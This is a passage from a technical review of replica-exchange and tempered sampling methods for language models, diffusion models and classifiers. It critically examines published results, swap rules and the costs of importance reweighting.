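This order agrees with the theory, but some of the differences may be noise. The main MATH500 ladder runs from 2.35 to 2.9. Five rungs with equal differences would be at 2.35, 2.49, 2.63, 2.76 and 2.9, and five with equal ratios would be at 2.35, 2.48, 2.61, 2.75 and 2.9. Before rounding, no exponent differs by more than 0.015. If the spacing experiment used a similar range, such small changes seem unlikely to affect accuracy.

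The number of local steps had a clearer effect. Compared with one step per block, four steps added 3.0 points on MATH500 and 4.1 on HumanEval, and ten steps added 4.4 and 6.6. The gains did not rise steadily with the number of steps.

### The comparison with frontier models

Theodoropoulos and colleagues also claim that a model with 9 billion parameters can match frontier models. With three rungs, Qwen3.5-9B scored 85.9 per cent on GPQA, 93.3 per cent on AIME and 84.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench. They list GPT-5 at 85.4, 95.0 and 84.6 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5 at 86.6, 93.3 and 87.1 per cent.

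The models in this comparison date from 2025, so they were no longer at the frontier when the paper appeared in September 2026. The scores of Opus 4.5 and a third model, GLM 4.7, come from other reports, which may have used different prompts or token limits. The lead over GPT-5 on GPQA is one question out of 198, and GPT-5 is ahead by one problem on AIME.

Ordinary sampling from Qwen3.5-9B gets 82.4 per cent on GPQA and 81.9 on LiveCodeBench, so most of the performance on those two benchmarks comes from the model. The gain from replica exchange is larger on AIME, where the score rises from 82.3 to 93.3 per cent, or by between six and seven problems. Karan and Du's chain did worse than ordinary sampling on GPQA and AIME, at 77.6 and 78.7 per cent.

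These runs probably did little Markov chain sampling. On LiveCodeBench, the sampler writes the whole answer as one block, then makes five attempts to revise it. Each attempt picks a restart position uniformly from 131,072, and changes nothing if that position falls after the end of the answer. For a 20,000-token answer, a chain would make 0.8 real attempts on average, and 44 per cent of chains would make none. The cold rung would then often return a first draft, either its own or one that a swap brought from a hotter rung. Since swaps tend to move more probable texts to the cold rung, the procedure would behave much like a random choice among three drafts that favours the more probable ones. That may be a good way to answer hard questions, even though the sampler is far from converged.

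### Replicas of different lengths

In the prefix ladder of He and colleagues, all replicas have the same exponent. One replica holds the first 192 tokens of an answer, the next one the first 384, and so on up to 3,072. A swap removes the last chunk v from the longer of two neighbouring texts and adds a new chunk u to the shorter one. If q is the distribution that generates chunks, the acceptance ratio for the power distribution is

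R = [p(u)^β / q(u)] ÷ [p(v)^β / q(v)],

where each probability is conditional on the text before the chunk. The experiments use β = 4 and a token temperature of 1/4 for q. The powers of p then cancel, as they do in Karan and Du's local move, and R depends only on how uncertain the model was along the two chunks.

These swaps are the only moves in the algorithm. The shortest text is empty, so a swap with it proposes a completely new opening. A 600-token answer has four chunks, so a new opening needs at least four accepted swaps before it becomes a complete answer.

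For texts of fixed length, the swap rule leaves the target distribution exactly unchanged. It is less clear whether this holds when texts can end at different lengths. If an accepted chunk contains an end marker, the sampler discards all longer replicas. If the last chunk has no end marker, the sampler adds chunks until an end marker appears. Neither step has its own acceptance test, so the usual Metropolis argument does not cover them.

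The paper compares replica exchange with sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial texts at once and repeatedly copies those with high weights while dropping others. Both methods had the same budget, which allowed 15 texts for sequential Monte Carlo and 30 rounds of alternating swaps for replica exchange.

| MATH500 | Token temperature | Replica exchange | Sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
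| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.5% | 74.6% | 77.0% |
| Same, with the best entropy factor | – | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3% | 67.9% | 70.2% |
| Same, with the best entropy factor | – | 70.4% | 72.0% |

The entropy factor changes the target by multiplying each chunk's weight by exp(−λH), where H is the model's average next-token entropy over the chunk. This favours passages in which the model is confident. He and colleagues tried λ = 100, 500 and 1,000. The table shows the best of the three results for each case, so the gain looks slightly larger than it would with a value chosen in advance.

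Without the entropy factor, replica exchange beats token temperature by 4.6 to 6.1 points. He et al. also report that it improves faster with added compute than Karan and Du's chain. They attribute this to the shorter replicas, which serve as checkpoints so that the sampler does not depend on long rewrites. But Karan and Du reported 74.8 per cent for their chain with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation, while replica exchange got 74.6 per cent with a budget of about fifteen answers. The two groups may have graded answers differently, so this comparison does not refute the claim of faster improvement, but it suggests that any advantage is small.

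Sharpening the target distribution hardly helped Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on GPQA. Replica exchange scored 48.3 per cent with the model's own distribution as the target and at most 49.1 per cent with a sharper one, a difference of fewer than two questions. Adding the entropy factor raised the best score to 51.2 per cent.

### Best-of-N as a cheaper alternative

According to the abstract of the paper by He and colleagues, their methods scale better than best-of-N. But according to the results section, best-of-N that chose the answer with the highest likelihood beat replica exchange on MATH500 and did about as well as sequential Monte Carlo. The comparison also included a version that picks the best chunk at every stage.

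Theodoropoulos and colleagues found that parallel tempering beat best-of-N in all six comparisons of single answers. With majority voting over each method's answers, best-of-N was slightly ahead on MATH500, with 89.2 against 88.8 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 90.3 against 90.0 per cent for Qwen3-8B, while parallel tempering still led on GPQA and AIME by 0.4 to 3.1 points. Someone who only wants correct answers should therefore try independent sampling first, since it is simple and has no ladder to tune.

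Best-of-N does not estimate how common a behaviour is under the power distribution. In the earlier example, the model has one code answer with probability 0.4 and three prose answers with probability 0.2 each. Choosing the most probable of N independent answers returns code unless all N are prose, so the probability of code is 1 − 0.6^N, which is 64 per cent for N = 2, 87 per cent for N = 4 and 99.95 per cent for N = 15. The power distribution at β = 4 gives code 84 per cent. Best-of-4 happens to be close, but drawing more answers makes the estimate worse, whereas a correct Markov chain gets closer to 84 per cent the longer it runs.

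### Masked diffusion models for proteins and DNA

Masked diffusion models generate a sequence by filling in masked positions, often several at once. Lu, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improving the Efficacy of Test-Time Steering in Masked Diffusion Models*, combine them with parallel tempering in a method called PT-MDM. It targets the model's distribution tilted by a reward, such as the predicted stability of a protein, and tempers only the reward.

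Each of the ten replicas repeatedly masks some positions of its sequence, lets the model fill them in, and accepts the result with probability

min(1, exp(β_k · (R(new) − R(old)))).

Hot chains mask a larger fraction than cold ones, so they make bigger changes. For text generated from left to right, a comparable approach would be to rewrite longer endings on the hot chains than on the cold ones.

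The swaps are exact, as on any ladder that tempers only a reward, but the local moves may not be. Lu and colleagues prove that the acceptance rule above is exact if the masked positions are a uniformly random set of fixed size, assuming that the model fills them in according to their true joint distribution given the rest. But the paper defines a model that predicts each masked position separately. Suppose two positions always match, so that AA and BB each have probability 1/2. If the sampler masks both, separate predictions produce AB or BA half of the time. The acceptance rule depends only on the reward, so it does not remove these impossible sequences.

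A second version masks the positions where the model is least confident. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is then no longer exact, even under their assumptions.

| Method | Protein stability score | Protein success rate | DNA activity score | DNA accessibility check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | −0.54 | 34.4% | 0.17 | 1.5% |
| Best of 10 | 0.36 | 56.2% | 1.79 | 7.6% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 0.66 | 63.6% | 4.15 | 39.9% |
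| PT-MDM, random masks | 0.92 | 71.2% | 5.88 | 20.4% |
| PT-MDM, low-confidence masks | 0.92 | 71.2% | 6.85 | 52.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 1.10 | 78.6% | 5.61 | 92.5% |

A protein counts as a success if its predicted stability is positive and its predicted structure is close to the intended one. For DNA, the activity score is the reward, and a separate classifier that the sampler does not use checks accessibility.

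The DNA results give reason for caution about using reward to measure success. With low-confidence masks, PT-MDM has a higher activity score than the fine-tuned model, but only 53 per cent of its sequences pass the accessibility check, compared with 93 per cent of the fine-tuned model's. Lu and colleagues say the sampler could be exploiting errors in the reward model, or the two measures could simply be inconsistent.

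The experiments do not isolate the effect of the swaps. Using one chain instead of ten lowered the protein stability score to 0.70 and the success rate to 63.8 per cent, but it removed the hotter chains and their larger masks as well as the swaps. The figures for sequential Monte Carlo and the fine-tuned model come from an earlier paper. In a separate comparison, PT-MDM again found more high-scoring proteins than best-of-N and sequential Monte Carlo. That comparison equalised the number of times each method ran the diffusion model, but not the number of times it evaluated the reward.

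### Starting noise for image generation

Diffusion image models turn random noise into a picture step by step, and some starting noises lead to better pictures than others. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* uses replica exchange to choose the starting noise. Its method, PATHS, runs four chains over noise vectors. A vector's reward is a score for the model's one-step prediction of the final image, such as how well the objects match a requested layout.

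The temperatures are 1, 2, 4 and 8 for layouts, and 1, 4, 16 and 64 for prompts that ask for a certain number of objects. Each chain makes 125 steps, and the sampler proposes swaps every five steps. It then takes 20 noise vectors from the coldest chain and turns them into images with sequential Monte Carlo.

The paper proves that the local moves and the swaps leave the distribution over noise exactly unchanged, but the guarantee covers only the noise. The reward of a one-step guess can differ from the reward of the finished image, and sequential Monte Carlo with 20 particles only approximates its target.

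The control runs four independent chains at the coldest temperature and returns the chain with the highest reward. Both methods use 1,000 reward evaluations in total. On layouts, PATHS had slightly better overlap with the requested boxes (0.366 against 0.355), as measured by a detector that was not part of the reward, and a better score from a model of human preferences (0.949 against 0.826). On counting, its average error was 1.34, compared with 1.61 for the control.

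Counting improved only on the hard prompts, those with 25 or more objects, where the error fell from 2.46 to 1.73. With fewer objects, it rose from 0.76 to 0.96. On layouts with four objects, the preference score was much higher than the control's, but the overlap with the boxes was practically the same. The samples are small, with 25 layout prompts, 20 counting prompts and two or three images per prompt. The control also lacks hot chains, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from swaps and how much from tempering.

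### Evidence about proportions

On a given problem, a converged sampler's accuracy equals the total probability that the power distribution gives to correct answers. Nobody knows this probability for the benchmarks above, so a higher score may mean that a sampler has come closer to it or has overshot it.

The scores can still show that a sampler has not converged. In the experiments of Theodoropoulos and colleagues, the coldest rung has the same target whether swaps are ordered, alternating or absent, so all three samplers would have the same accuracy after enough steps. On MATH500 with Qwen3-8B, they scored 88.0, 85.9 and 84.9 per cent respectively. Unless these differences are due to chance, at least two of the samplers had not reached the target. The spread between runs makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap between ordered swaps and no swaps. Swaps raised accuracy, but the experiment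 does not show whether they brought the sampled proportions closer to the correct ones.

Samples from p(x) · exp(βR(x)) should have that distribution's average reward, so a higher reward is not always better. On DNA, the two versions of PT-MDM had average activity scores of 5.88 and 6.85. If both used the same β, at most one of these averages can be correct.

He and colleagues address the question more directly when they measure variety by counting how often at least one of k answers is correct. Sequential Monte Carlo does better with a single answer, but it improves only slightly as k grows because most of its texts are copies of a few ancestors. Replica exchange starts lower, keeps improving and eventually overtakes it. This is good evidence that replica exchange loses fewer of the alternatives, but weaker evidence that it samples them in the right proportions, because a sampler can return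 two strategies equally often even when one is much more probable under the target. The test also uses the first k answers from the replica exchange run, and the variety in these early answers may come from the initial drafts.

Only toy examples compare a sampler with known probabilities. The two-token example of Theodoropoulos and colleagues uses a single chain, so it tests the repaired local moves but not the swaps. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* plots samples from a target with one dominant mode and eight rare ones. The samples from PATHS look closest to the target, while the independent chains get stuck in the wrong modes. But the comparison is only visual, and the rare modes have so little weight that they are hard to see even in the plot of the target. The best quantitative evidence that replica exchange samples modes in the correct proportions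 still comes from outside language models. For example, Zhang and colleagues used learned swaps to recover the right mode probabilities on a small particle system.

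## Sampling the inputs that a classifier assigns to one class

A classifier takes an input, such as an email or an image, and gives each possible label a probability. To find out what kinds of email a fraud filter flags, and how common each kind is, one can sample from

π_β(x) ∝ π₀(x) · c(y | x)^β,

where c(y | x) is the classifier's probability for the label y and π₀ is a reference distribution over inputs. At β = 0 the classifier has no influence. At β = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and it gives the inputs that would carry the label if the classifier drew every label at random from its own probabilities. Larger exponents favour inputs about which the classifier is more confident.

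For a rare label, sampling at β = 1 can produce many inputs that the classifier would not assign to that label. Suppose 1 per cent of emails are fraudulent and the filter gives them a fraud probability of 0.99, while it gives every other email 0.01. The two groups then have equal weight, 0.01 × 0.99 and 0.99 × 0.01, so half of the samples are ordinary emails that the filter would let through. At β = 2, fraudulent emails make up 99 per cent of the samples. Another option is to restrict the target to inputs with c above 1/2.

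### Why the reference distribution matters

A uniform reference counts every possible input equally. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ grey-scale images of 28 × 28 pixels, and nearly all of them look like static. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates how the outputs of a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones are distributed over all these images. The network classified 97.8 per cent of its test images correctly. Its output is a logit, log(c/(1−c)), where c is the probability of a one. Real digits had logits between −20 and 12, but most possible images had logits around −55, which corresponds to a probability of practically 1 that they show zeros. According to the estimate, images with a logit of −20 are e²⁰⁰⁰ times rarer than those with logits around −55.

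Conditioning on the label "one" would not remove this noise. Raising the logit from −55 to −20 multiplies c by about e³⁵, far too little to offset a factor of e²⁰⁰⁰. At β = 1, nearly all samples would still be static that the network classifies as a zero, even if the estimated exponent were ten times too large.

When the reference distribution is a language model or an image generator, most samples are plausible inputs, but the results also depend on the generator. If it never produces a certain kind of email, the samples will not include any, even if the classifier would flag them with high confidence.

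Some classifiers also define a density over inputs that can serve as the reference. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes joint energy-based models, in which the scores f_y(x) that determine the label probabilities also define a density proportional to Σ_y exp(f_y(x)). Multiplying this density by c(y | x) leaves exp(f_y(x)), so the score for one label is the log-probability of the target at β = 1, up to a constant. Using this density as the reference only makes sense if training has fitted it. Ordinary classifier training does not, because adding the same number to all of an input's scores changes the density but none of the label probabilities.

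One label can cover several kinds of input, either because the category is varied (scams include fake invoices and fake lottery wins) or because the classifier relies on shortcuts. In *Evaluation of human-model prediction difference on the Internet Scale of Data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the small language model DistilBERT to recognise positive sentiment, with 91 per cent accuracy. Inputs sampled at high logits suggested that the model relies mainly on positive keywords and little on grammar. Its positive class therefore contains both real praise and jumbles of cheerful words. The jumbles dominate under a uniform reference distribution, but using a language model as the reference would favour real praise.

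### Drawing from the reference and rejecting

The simplest exact method is again to draw inputs from π₀ and keep each with probability c(y | x)^β. In the fraud example at β = 1, this keeps about one draw in 50. Because the samples are independent, the probability of missing a given kind of input is easy to calculate. If that kind makes up 1 per cent of the target, the probability that 500 samples contain none of it is 0.7 per cent.

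A ladder is worthwhile only if it takes less compute than rejection sampling. With K rungs and an autocorrelation time of τ rounds, it needs about K · τ local moves per independent sample. Rejection sampling needs about 1/P draws, where P is the share of draws it keeps. If a local move takes as much compute as a draw, the ladder takes less compute when K · τ is below 1/P. With four rungs, τ must be below 12.5 rounds if P is 2 per cent, or below 250,000 rounds if P is one in a million.

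At one second per draw, collecting 1,000 samples by rejection takes 14 hours if P is 2 per cent and 32 years if P is one in a million. Rejection also requires a reference distribution that one can sample directly. *Energy-based models for inverse imaging problems* (2025) notes that direct sampling is often impossible for the complex energy functions used in imaging, so Markov chains are much more popular there.

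A small P does not guarantee that a ladder will help. If one email in a million has a fraud probability near 1 and all others have exactly the same tiny probability, the classifier's output cannot guide a chain toward the fraudulent emails, so the chain finds them only by chance, as rejection does. But suppose fraud has six signs, each present in a tenth of the emails that have the previous ones, and each sign raises c tenfold. A chain whose local moves can keep the existing signs while adding another needs on the order of ten tries per sign, compared with a million draws to get all six at once.

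### Tempering the input of a generator

Replica exchange can use an image generator as the reference without computing the probability of any image. Luu, Hartmann and Wang (2026), in *Posterior sampling by source-space MCMC via prior-based few-step transport maps*, use a generator S that turns a vector z of normally distributed random numbers into an image in one or a few steps. Their chains move through the vectors. From z, a chain proposes

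z′ = cos(h) · z + sin(h) · ξ,

where ξ is a new random vector and h sets the step size. If z has a standard normal distribution, so does z′, and the proposal leaves the reference unchanged. The acceptance probability therefore depends only on the factor w that multiplies the reference:

min(1, [w(S(z′)) / w(S(z))]^β).

Setting w to the classifier's probability c gives this section's target distribution. At β = 0 the chain accepts every proposal, and with h = π/2 each proposal is an independent draw from the generator.

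The image experiment replaced the classifier's probability with a score from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a caption, and set w to exp(200 × score). For a caption about a golden retriever running through autumn leaves, eight ladders of eight rungs produced 8,000 images in 2.4 hours. Their average score was 0.381, compared with 0.286 when Luu and colleagues took the best of 12 independent images for each sample. Each method generated about 96,000 images in total. An image with the higher score has about 160 million times the weight of one with the lower score, so rejection sampling would almost never accept an ordinary draw.

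The higher score does not show that the ladders found every kind of image that fits the caption. The evidence on proportions comes from two synthetic 32-variable problems, for which Luu and colleagues could compute the correct distribution numerically. The histograms from their ladders differed from that distribution by 0.09 to 0.13 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (disjoint).

### Using gradients to choose changes

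Without a suitable generator, a chain has to change pixels or tokens directly. Most random changes make little difference or make the input worse, and testing every possible change separately takes a lot of computation. The discrete Langevin proposal, which Zhang, Liu and Liu published in 2022, uses a single gradient to estimate the effects of all these changes at once.

Let U(x) be the logarithm of the target, up to a constant, and let g_i be its derivative with respect to position i. Changing x_i to x′_i alters U by approximately g_i (x′_i − x_i). At exponent β, the sampler then chooses a new value for each position independently, with probability proportional to

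exp(½ β g_i (x′_i − x_i) − (x′_i − x_i)² / (2α)).

The first term favours changes that should raise U. The second discourages all changes, but does so less strongly when the step size α is large. Because of the factor ½, the ratio of the proposal weights for a change and its reversal is exp(β × estimated change in U). If the estimate is good, this ratio roughly cancels the ratio of the target probabilities, so the sampler accepts most proposals.

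With α = 0.2 and β = 1, the proposal flips a binary pixel with probability 7.6 per cent if the flip is estimated to leave U unchanged, 38 per cent if it is estimated to raise U by 4, and 1.1 per cent if it is estimated to lower U by 4. At β = 0.25, the last two probabilities become 12 and 4.7 per cent, so the hot chain's proposals depend less on the gradient. A Metropolis-Hastings test corrects for errors in the estimates, but it requires a second gradient at the proposed input.

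These chains can still get stuck, because a gradient only describes the area immediately around the current input. Two papers therefore add replica exchange. *Exploring Non-Convex Discrete Energy Landscapes* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses two chains and gives the hotter one a larger step size. *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering* (Liang, Jia and Zhou, 2025) uses a longer ladder of temperatures that reaches down to β = 0, and spaces them to equalise the swap rates measured in a pilot run.

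Both papers replace the usual swap rule with one that also depends on the chains' previous states. Zheng and colleagues argue that the usual rule might violate detailed balance in discrete spaces, but its derivation never assumes that the states are continuous. Their own rule is

log R = (β_c − β_h) · [(U_h − U_c) now − (U_h − U_c) one round earlier].

If neither chain has moved since the last round, log R is 0 and the sampler accepts any swap, however badly the states fit. Suppose a single pixel should be on 75 per cent of the time on the cold rung and 50 per cent on the hot one. Even if every local move drew a perfect new sample, swapping by this rule in every round would leave the cold pixel on only 69 per cent of the time. The rule in the paper by Liang and colleagues adds the earlier difference instead of subtracting it, and it is not exact either. Users of these samplers should keep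 the usual rule.

### Tests on small models

The clearest evidence that the hot chains help comes from artificial two-dimensional targets. On three of them, plain discrete Langevin found only half of the modes in 100,000 steps, while the two-chain sampler of Zheng and colleagues found every mode. On another, flower-shaped target, the two-chain sampler's samples were further from the target than those of two competing single-chain samplers.

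The other tests use three kinds of model:

- An Ising model is a grid of binary variables in which neighbours tend to agree.
- A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is a network that defines a distribution over binary inputs through a layer of hidden units. A specialised sampler for this structure provides the reference samples.
- A deep energy-based model is a neural network whose output is the logarithm of an input's probability, up to a constant.

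In the table, the rows with two rungs come from Zheng and colleagues and the others from Liang and colleagues. Better results have lower error and distance and higher log-likelihood.

| Test | Rungs | Best single chain | Replica exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ising model, log error | 2 | −4.69 ± 0.21 | −4.88 ± 0.20 |
| RBM, MNIST digits, log distance | 2 | −6.33 ± 0.06 | −6.35 ± 0.06 |
| RBM, MNIST digits, log distance | More | −6.66 ± 0.20 | −6.68 ± 0.19 |
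| RBM, Caltech silhouettes, log distance | 2 | −5.77 ± 0.05 | −5.81 ± 0.09 |
| RBM, Caltech silhouettes, log distance | More | −4.21 ± 0.20 | −4.98 ± 0.23 |
| Energy-based model, MNIST, log-likelihood | 2 | −84.6 ± 0.4 | −83.7 ± 0.9 |
| Energy-based model, MNIST, log-likelihood | More | −79.91 ± 0.06 | −79.62 ± 0.06 |
| Energy-based model, Caltech, log-likelihood | 2 | −107.9 ± 5.5 | −92.0 ± 2.6 |
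| Energy-based model, Caltech, log-likelihood | More | −89.3 ± 0.3 | −87.2 ± 0.3 |

On the Ising model, replica exchange reduced the error by about 18 per cent compared with the best single chain. But this target probably has only one mode, because the coupling between neighbours is at most 0.3, and a large square grid has separate mostly-on and mostly-off modes only above about 0.44. The result therefore shows faster mixing within a mode, which is useful, but replica exchange is meant to help chains move between modes.

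Most of the gains on restricted Boltzmann machines are no larger than the spread between runs. On all six datasets tested by Zheng and colleagues, the distance to the reference samples was 2 to 6 per cent smaller than for the next best sampler. Liang and colleagues also found small gains on four of their five datasets, but on the fifth, the Caltech silhouettes, the longer ladder cut the distance by about half.

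The gains on energy-based models are sometimes larger, but they are gains in log-likelihood, which measures how well the trained model fits new images. The sampler supplies examples during training, so a better log-likelihood suggests that the sampler was more useful for training, but not that it visited the modes in the right proportions.

All of these models take small binary inputs, and none of the tests involved conditioning on a class. A text classifier's input may have hundreds of tokens, each with tens of thousands of possible values. Replacing one token with another is a large jump, so the gradient at the old token may poorly predict the effect of the change. The sampler would also need gradients of the reference. If the reference is a language model, computing them means processing the whole text again at every step.

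### Flat-histogram sampling

Instead of running chains at several temperatures, one can make a single chain visit all output values equally often. Wang and Landau introduced an algorithm for this in physics in 2001. It estimates the density of states, which for a classifier is the number of possible inputs that produce each logit. With the logits z divided into bins, the algorithm works as follows:

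1. Set an estimate S(z) and a visit count H(z) to zero for every bin.
2. From the current input x with logit z, propose an input x′ with logit z′, and accept it with probability min(1, e^(S(z) − S(z′)) · q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x)).
3. Add a fixed amount to S for the bin that the chain is now in, and add 1 to H for that bin.
4. When all bins have had roughly the same number of visits, reset H, halve the amount added to S, and continue.

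Each visit to a bin makes the chain less likely to accept moves into it, which drives the chain away from common outputs towards rare ones. By the end, S(z) approximates the logarithm of the number of inputs in each bin, up to a constant. Under a uniform reference, a bin's share of the target is proportional to e^S(z) · c(z)^β, so a single run covers every exponent β. For another reference π₀, multiplying the acceptance ratio by π₀(x′)/π₀(x) makes S(z) an estimate of the logarithm of the reference probability in each bin.

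A chain can visit all logits equally often and still miss some kinds of input. Fake invoices and fake lottery wins can have the same logit, so the histogram of logits can be flat even if the chain has never sampled a fake lottery win.

Changing pixels at random is too slow for this algorithm. On the network that distinguishes zeros from ones, 60 million steps took around ten days and covered only logits from about −55 to −53. Liu and colleagues therefore use gradients to choose pixels, and their version covered logits from −55 to 18 within two passes through steps 2 to 4. They also tested it on a network for binary images of 5 × 5 pixels, where they could enumerate all 33.6 million inputs. The estimated histogram matched the true one almost exactly.

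On the larger images, they inspected hundreds of samples and found no recognisable digit, even among samples with logits typical of real digits. Images with higher logits more often had a black background, so they conjecture that the network may rely on the background to tell ones from zeros.

Liu and colleagues' estimate for the highest logits cannot be right. They report that images with a logit of 18 are e⁵⁵⁰⁰ times rarer than those around −55, but there are only about e⁴³⁴⁷ possible images, so the ratio between two non-empty bins cannot exceed that. The success on 5 × 5 images therefore did not extend to 28 × 28 images. The run on a larger network, ResNet-18, had not converged, and they draw no conclusions from its histogram.

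In the later study that included DistilBERT, the same group switched to parallel tempering and reweighted the samples to recover the number of inputs per output value. They checked the method on a small language model trained to produce eight digits whose sum is divisible by 30, and the results were close to a full enumeration of the 100 million possible sequences. They also applied the method to GPT-2 and Llama models on texts of 25 to 100 tokens, where this check is impossible.

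That study uses people's ratings of samples at each output value to calculate a precision for the whole input space. If r(z) is the average rating at output z and ρ(z) is the number of inputs there, precision is Σ r(z) ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z) over the accepted outputs. Because ρ(z) can vary enormously, the output value with the most inputs may determine almost the entire result, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. We can learn little from this precision about the inputs that users send.

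*Model-diff* (2024) compares two language models using sampled output distributions. It draws probable texts from each model and counts where the two models' predictions agree and disagree. Other work applies the Wang-Landau algorithm to a network's weights instead of its inputs. *Density of states in neural networks* (2024) estimates how many settings of the weights give each training loss, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) estimates how many give each combination of training and test accuracy.

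It is hard to find work from 2025 and 2026 that applies replica exchange or flat-histogram sampling to image or text classifiers. The closest example is the golden retriever experiment, which used a caption score instead of a class probability.

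## Reweighting tempered samples and what it costs

Samples need reweighting when they come from a distribution other than the target. Someone may have generated answers at a raised token temperature, perhaps for variety, and want to know how common each behaviour is at temperature 1. Someone else may have run a ladder and want to use the texts from its hot chains, which took most of the computation. *Fast Replica Exchange Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives two ways to recover the target from a ladder. One is to keep only the samples from the rung at the target temperature, and the other is to reweight the remaining samples and use them too.

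### Weights for tempered text

As before, token temperature 1/β gives each token the probability p(token)^β / Z, where Z adds up the powered probabilities of the whole vocabulary. If the target is the model itself, the importance weight of a text with T tokens is therefore

w(x) = p(x)^(1−β) · Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T.

If the samples come from a power distribution with exponent β_h and the target has exponent β_c, the weight is simpler:

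w(x) ∝ p(x)^(β_c − β_h).

The second formula needs only the text's log-probability. The first also needs Z at every position, which requires the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Some services return probabilities for only a few tokens, which is not enough to compute Z.

Leaving out the Z factors makes the estimates wrong. In the earlier example with one code answer (40 per cent) and three prose answers (20 per cent each), sampling at token temperature 2 gives code 45 per cent of the time. The correct weights are 0.89 for code and 1.09 for prose, which restore the 40 per cent. With the weight p(x)^(1/2) alone, the estimate would be 54 per cent, further from the truth than the unweighted 45 per cent.

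The weighted average Σ w(x) a(x) / Σ w(x), known as the self-normalised estimate, is biased. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) puts the bias at order 1/n for n samples. Suppose a token has probability 0.1 under the model and 0.25 at the sampling temperature. With one sample, the weight cancels and the estimate averages 25 per cent. With two samples it averages 15.6 per cent, and with 100 it averages 10.07 per cent. The bias is rarely the main problem, because the noise in the estimate shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

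### How the cost grows with length

Suppose that at every position a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another a probability of 0.1, whatever came before. At temperature 2 these become 0.75 and 0.25. The common token has a weight of 0.9/0.75 = 1.2, the rare one has a weight of 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, and the weight of a text is the product over its tokens. (Z is the same at every position, so token temperature and the power distribution agree here.)

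The weights average 1, and the mean squared weight per token is

0.75 × 1.2² + 0.25 × 0.4² = 1.12.

For independent tokens, these factors multiply to about 9.6 for 20 tokens and 83,500 for 100. Dividing the number of samples by the product gives the effective sample size to expect in a large sample. A thousand hot texts of 20 tokens are therefore about as informative as 104 texts sampled from the model, while at 100 tokens it takes about 83,500 hot texts to match one.

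The two distributions hardly overlap at 100 tokens. Texts from the model average 10 rare tokens, and hot texts average 25. About 58 per cent of the model's texts have 10 or fewer, but only one hot text in 7,300 does. A sample of a thousand hot texts will probably include none with 10 or fewer, and the weighted estimate of the average then tends to be around 13 rare tokens instead of 10.

Reweighting from a lower temperature is even worse, because the samples are too narrow and seldom include the texts with the largest weights. At temperature 1/2, the rare token has a sampling probability of 0.012 and a weight of 8.2. The mean squared weight is 1.64 per token, or about 19,800 for a text of 20 tokens.

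### Two measures of the required sample size

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, argue that the variance of the weights often exaggerates how many samples one needs. They show that the required number is roughly

exp(D), where D = average of log w(x) over texts from the target,

and w is scaled to average 1 over the sampling distribution. D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. In the example, D is 0.9 · log 1.2 + 0.1 · log 0.4 = 0.0725 per token. For 100 tokens exp(D) is about 1,400, compared with 83,500 for the mean squared weight.

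The two figures differ because they depend on different texts. A text with ten rare tokens is typical of the target and has a weight of 1,400, so such texts are 1,400 times rarer among hot samples than in the target. Texts with five rare tokens or fewer are less typical and make up under 6 per cent of the target, but they contribute 85 per cent of the mean squared weight. A sample that missed all of them but was otherwise accurate would misestimate the share of any behaviour by at most about 6 percentage points.

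*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) relates the variance of the weights to mean squared error, and the KL divergence to average absolute error. If the weights have infinite variance, the mean squared error can be infinite too, but the average absolute error may still be moderate once the sample size exceeds the threshold based on KL divergence. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) notes that a conservative user might still prefer to minimise the variance.

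The figure of 1,400 is a rough estimate rather than a recommended sample size, because the result holds on a logarithmic scale, with a margin that depends on how much log w varies among the target's texts. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) stresses that the theorems are more precise than the simple threshold in the abstract. Here log w has a standard deviation of 3.3, so the requirement could be 27 times larger or smaller. In fact 1,400 is too few, since that many hot texts would include on average only 0.2 with ten or fewer rare tokens. For 1,000 tokens the two measures differ more clearly, at about 10³¹ against 10⁴⁹, although both are far too large to be practical.

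The variance estimated from the samples can be small even when the reweighted estimate has not converged. Chatterjee and Diaconis tested this on a binomial target with 100 trials and success probability 0.7, using samples drawn with success probability 0.5. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small for all sample sizes up to a million, which gave a false impression of convergence. The largest weights were missing from the smaller samples, so they could not contribute to the variance estimate either.

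Two other checks would catch the failure in the token example. The first applies when the target is the model itself and the samples are drawn at a higher token temperature. The weights must then average 1 in the long run, but a thousand such texts of 100 tokens would typically give an average of about 0.3. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose the second check, which measures the largest weight as a share of the total. They suggest a limit such as 1 per cent for the average of this share over repeated samples. In the example it is roughly 40 per cent. They prove that the share must be small if the estimate has converged, but they give a counterexample in which it is small although the samples have missed a point with half of the target's probability.

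### Weighting only the tokens that matter

The first tokens of a text sometimes determine the behaviour of interest. If the first 12 tokens determine whether an answer is code or prose, one can multiply only their weights. This is exact for samples at a raised token temperature when the target is the model itself, because the later weights average 1 whatever the first 12 tokens are. In the example, the mean squared weight falls from 83,500 to 1.12¹², or 3.9.

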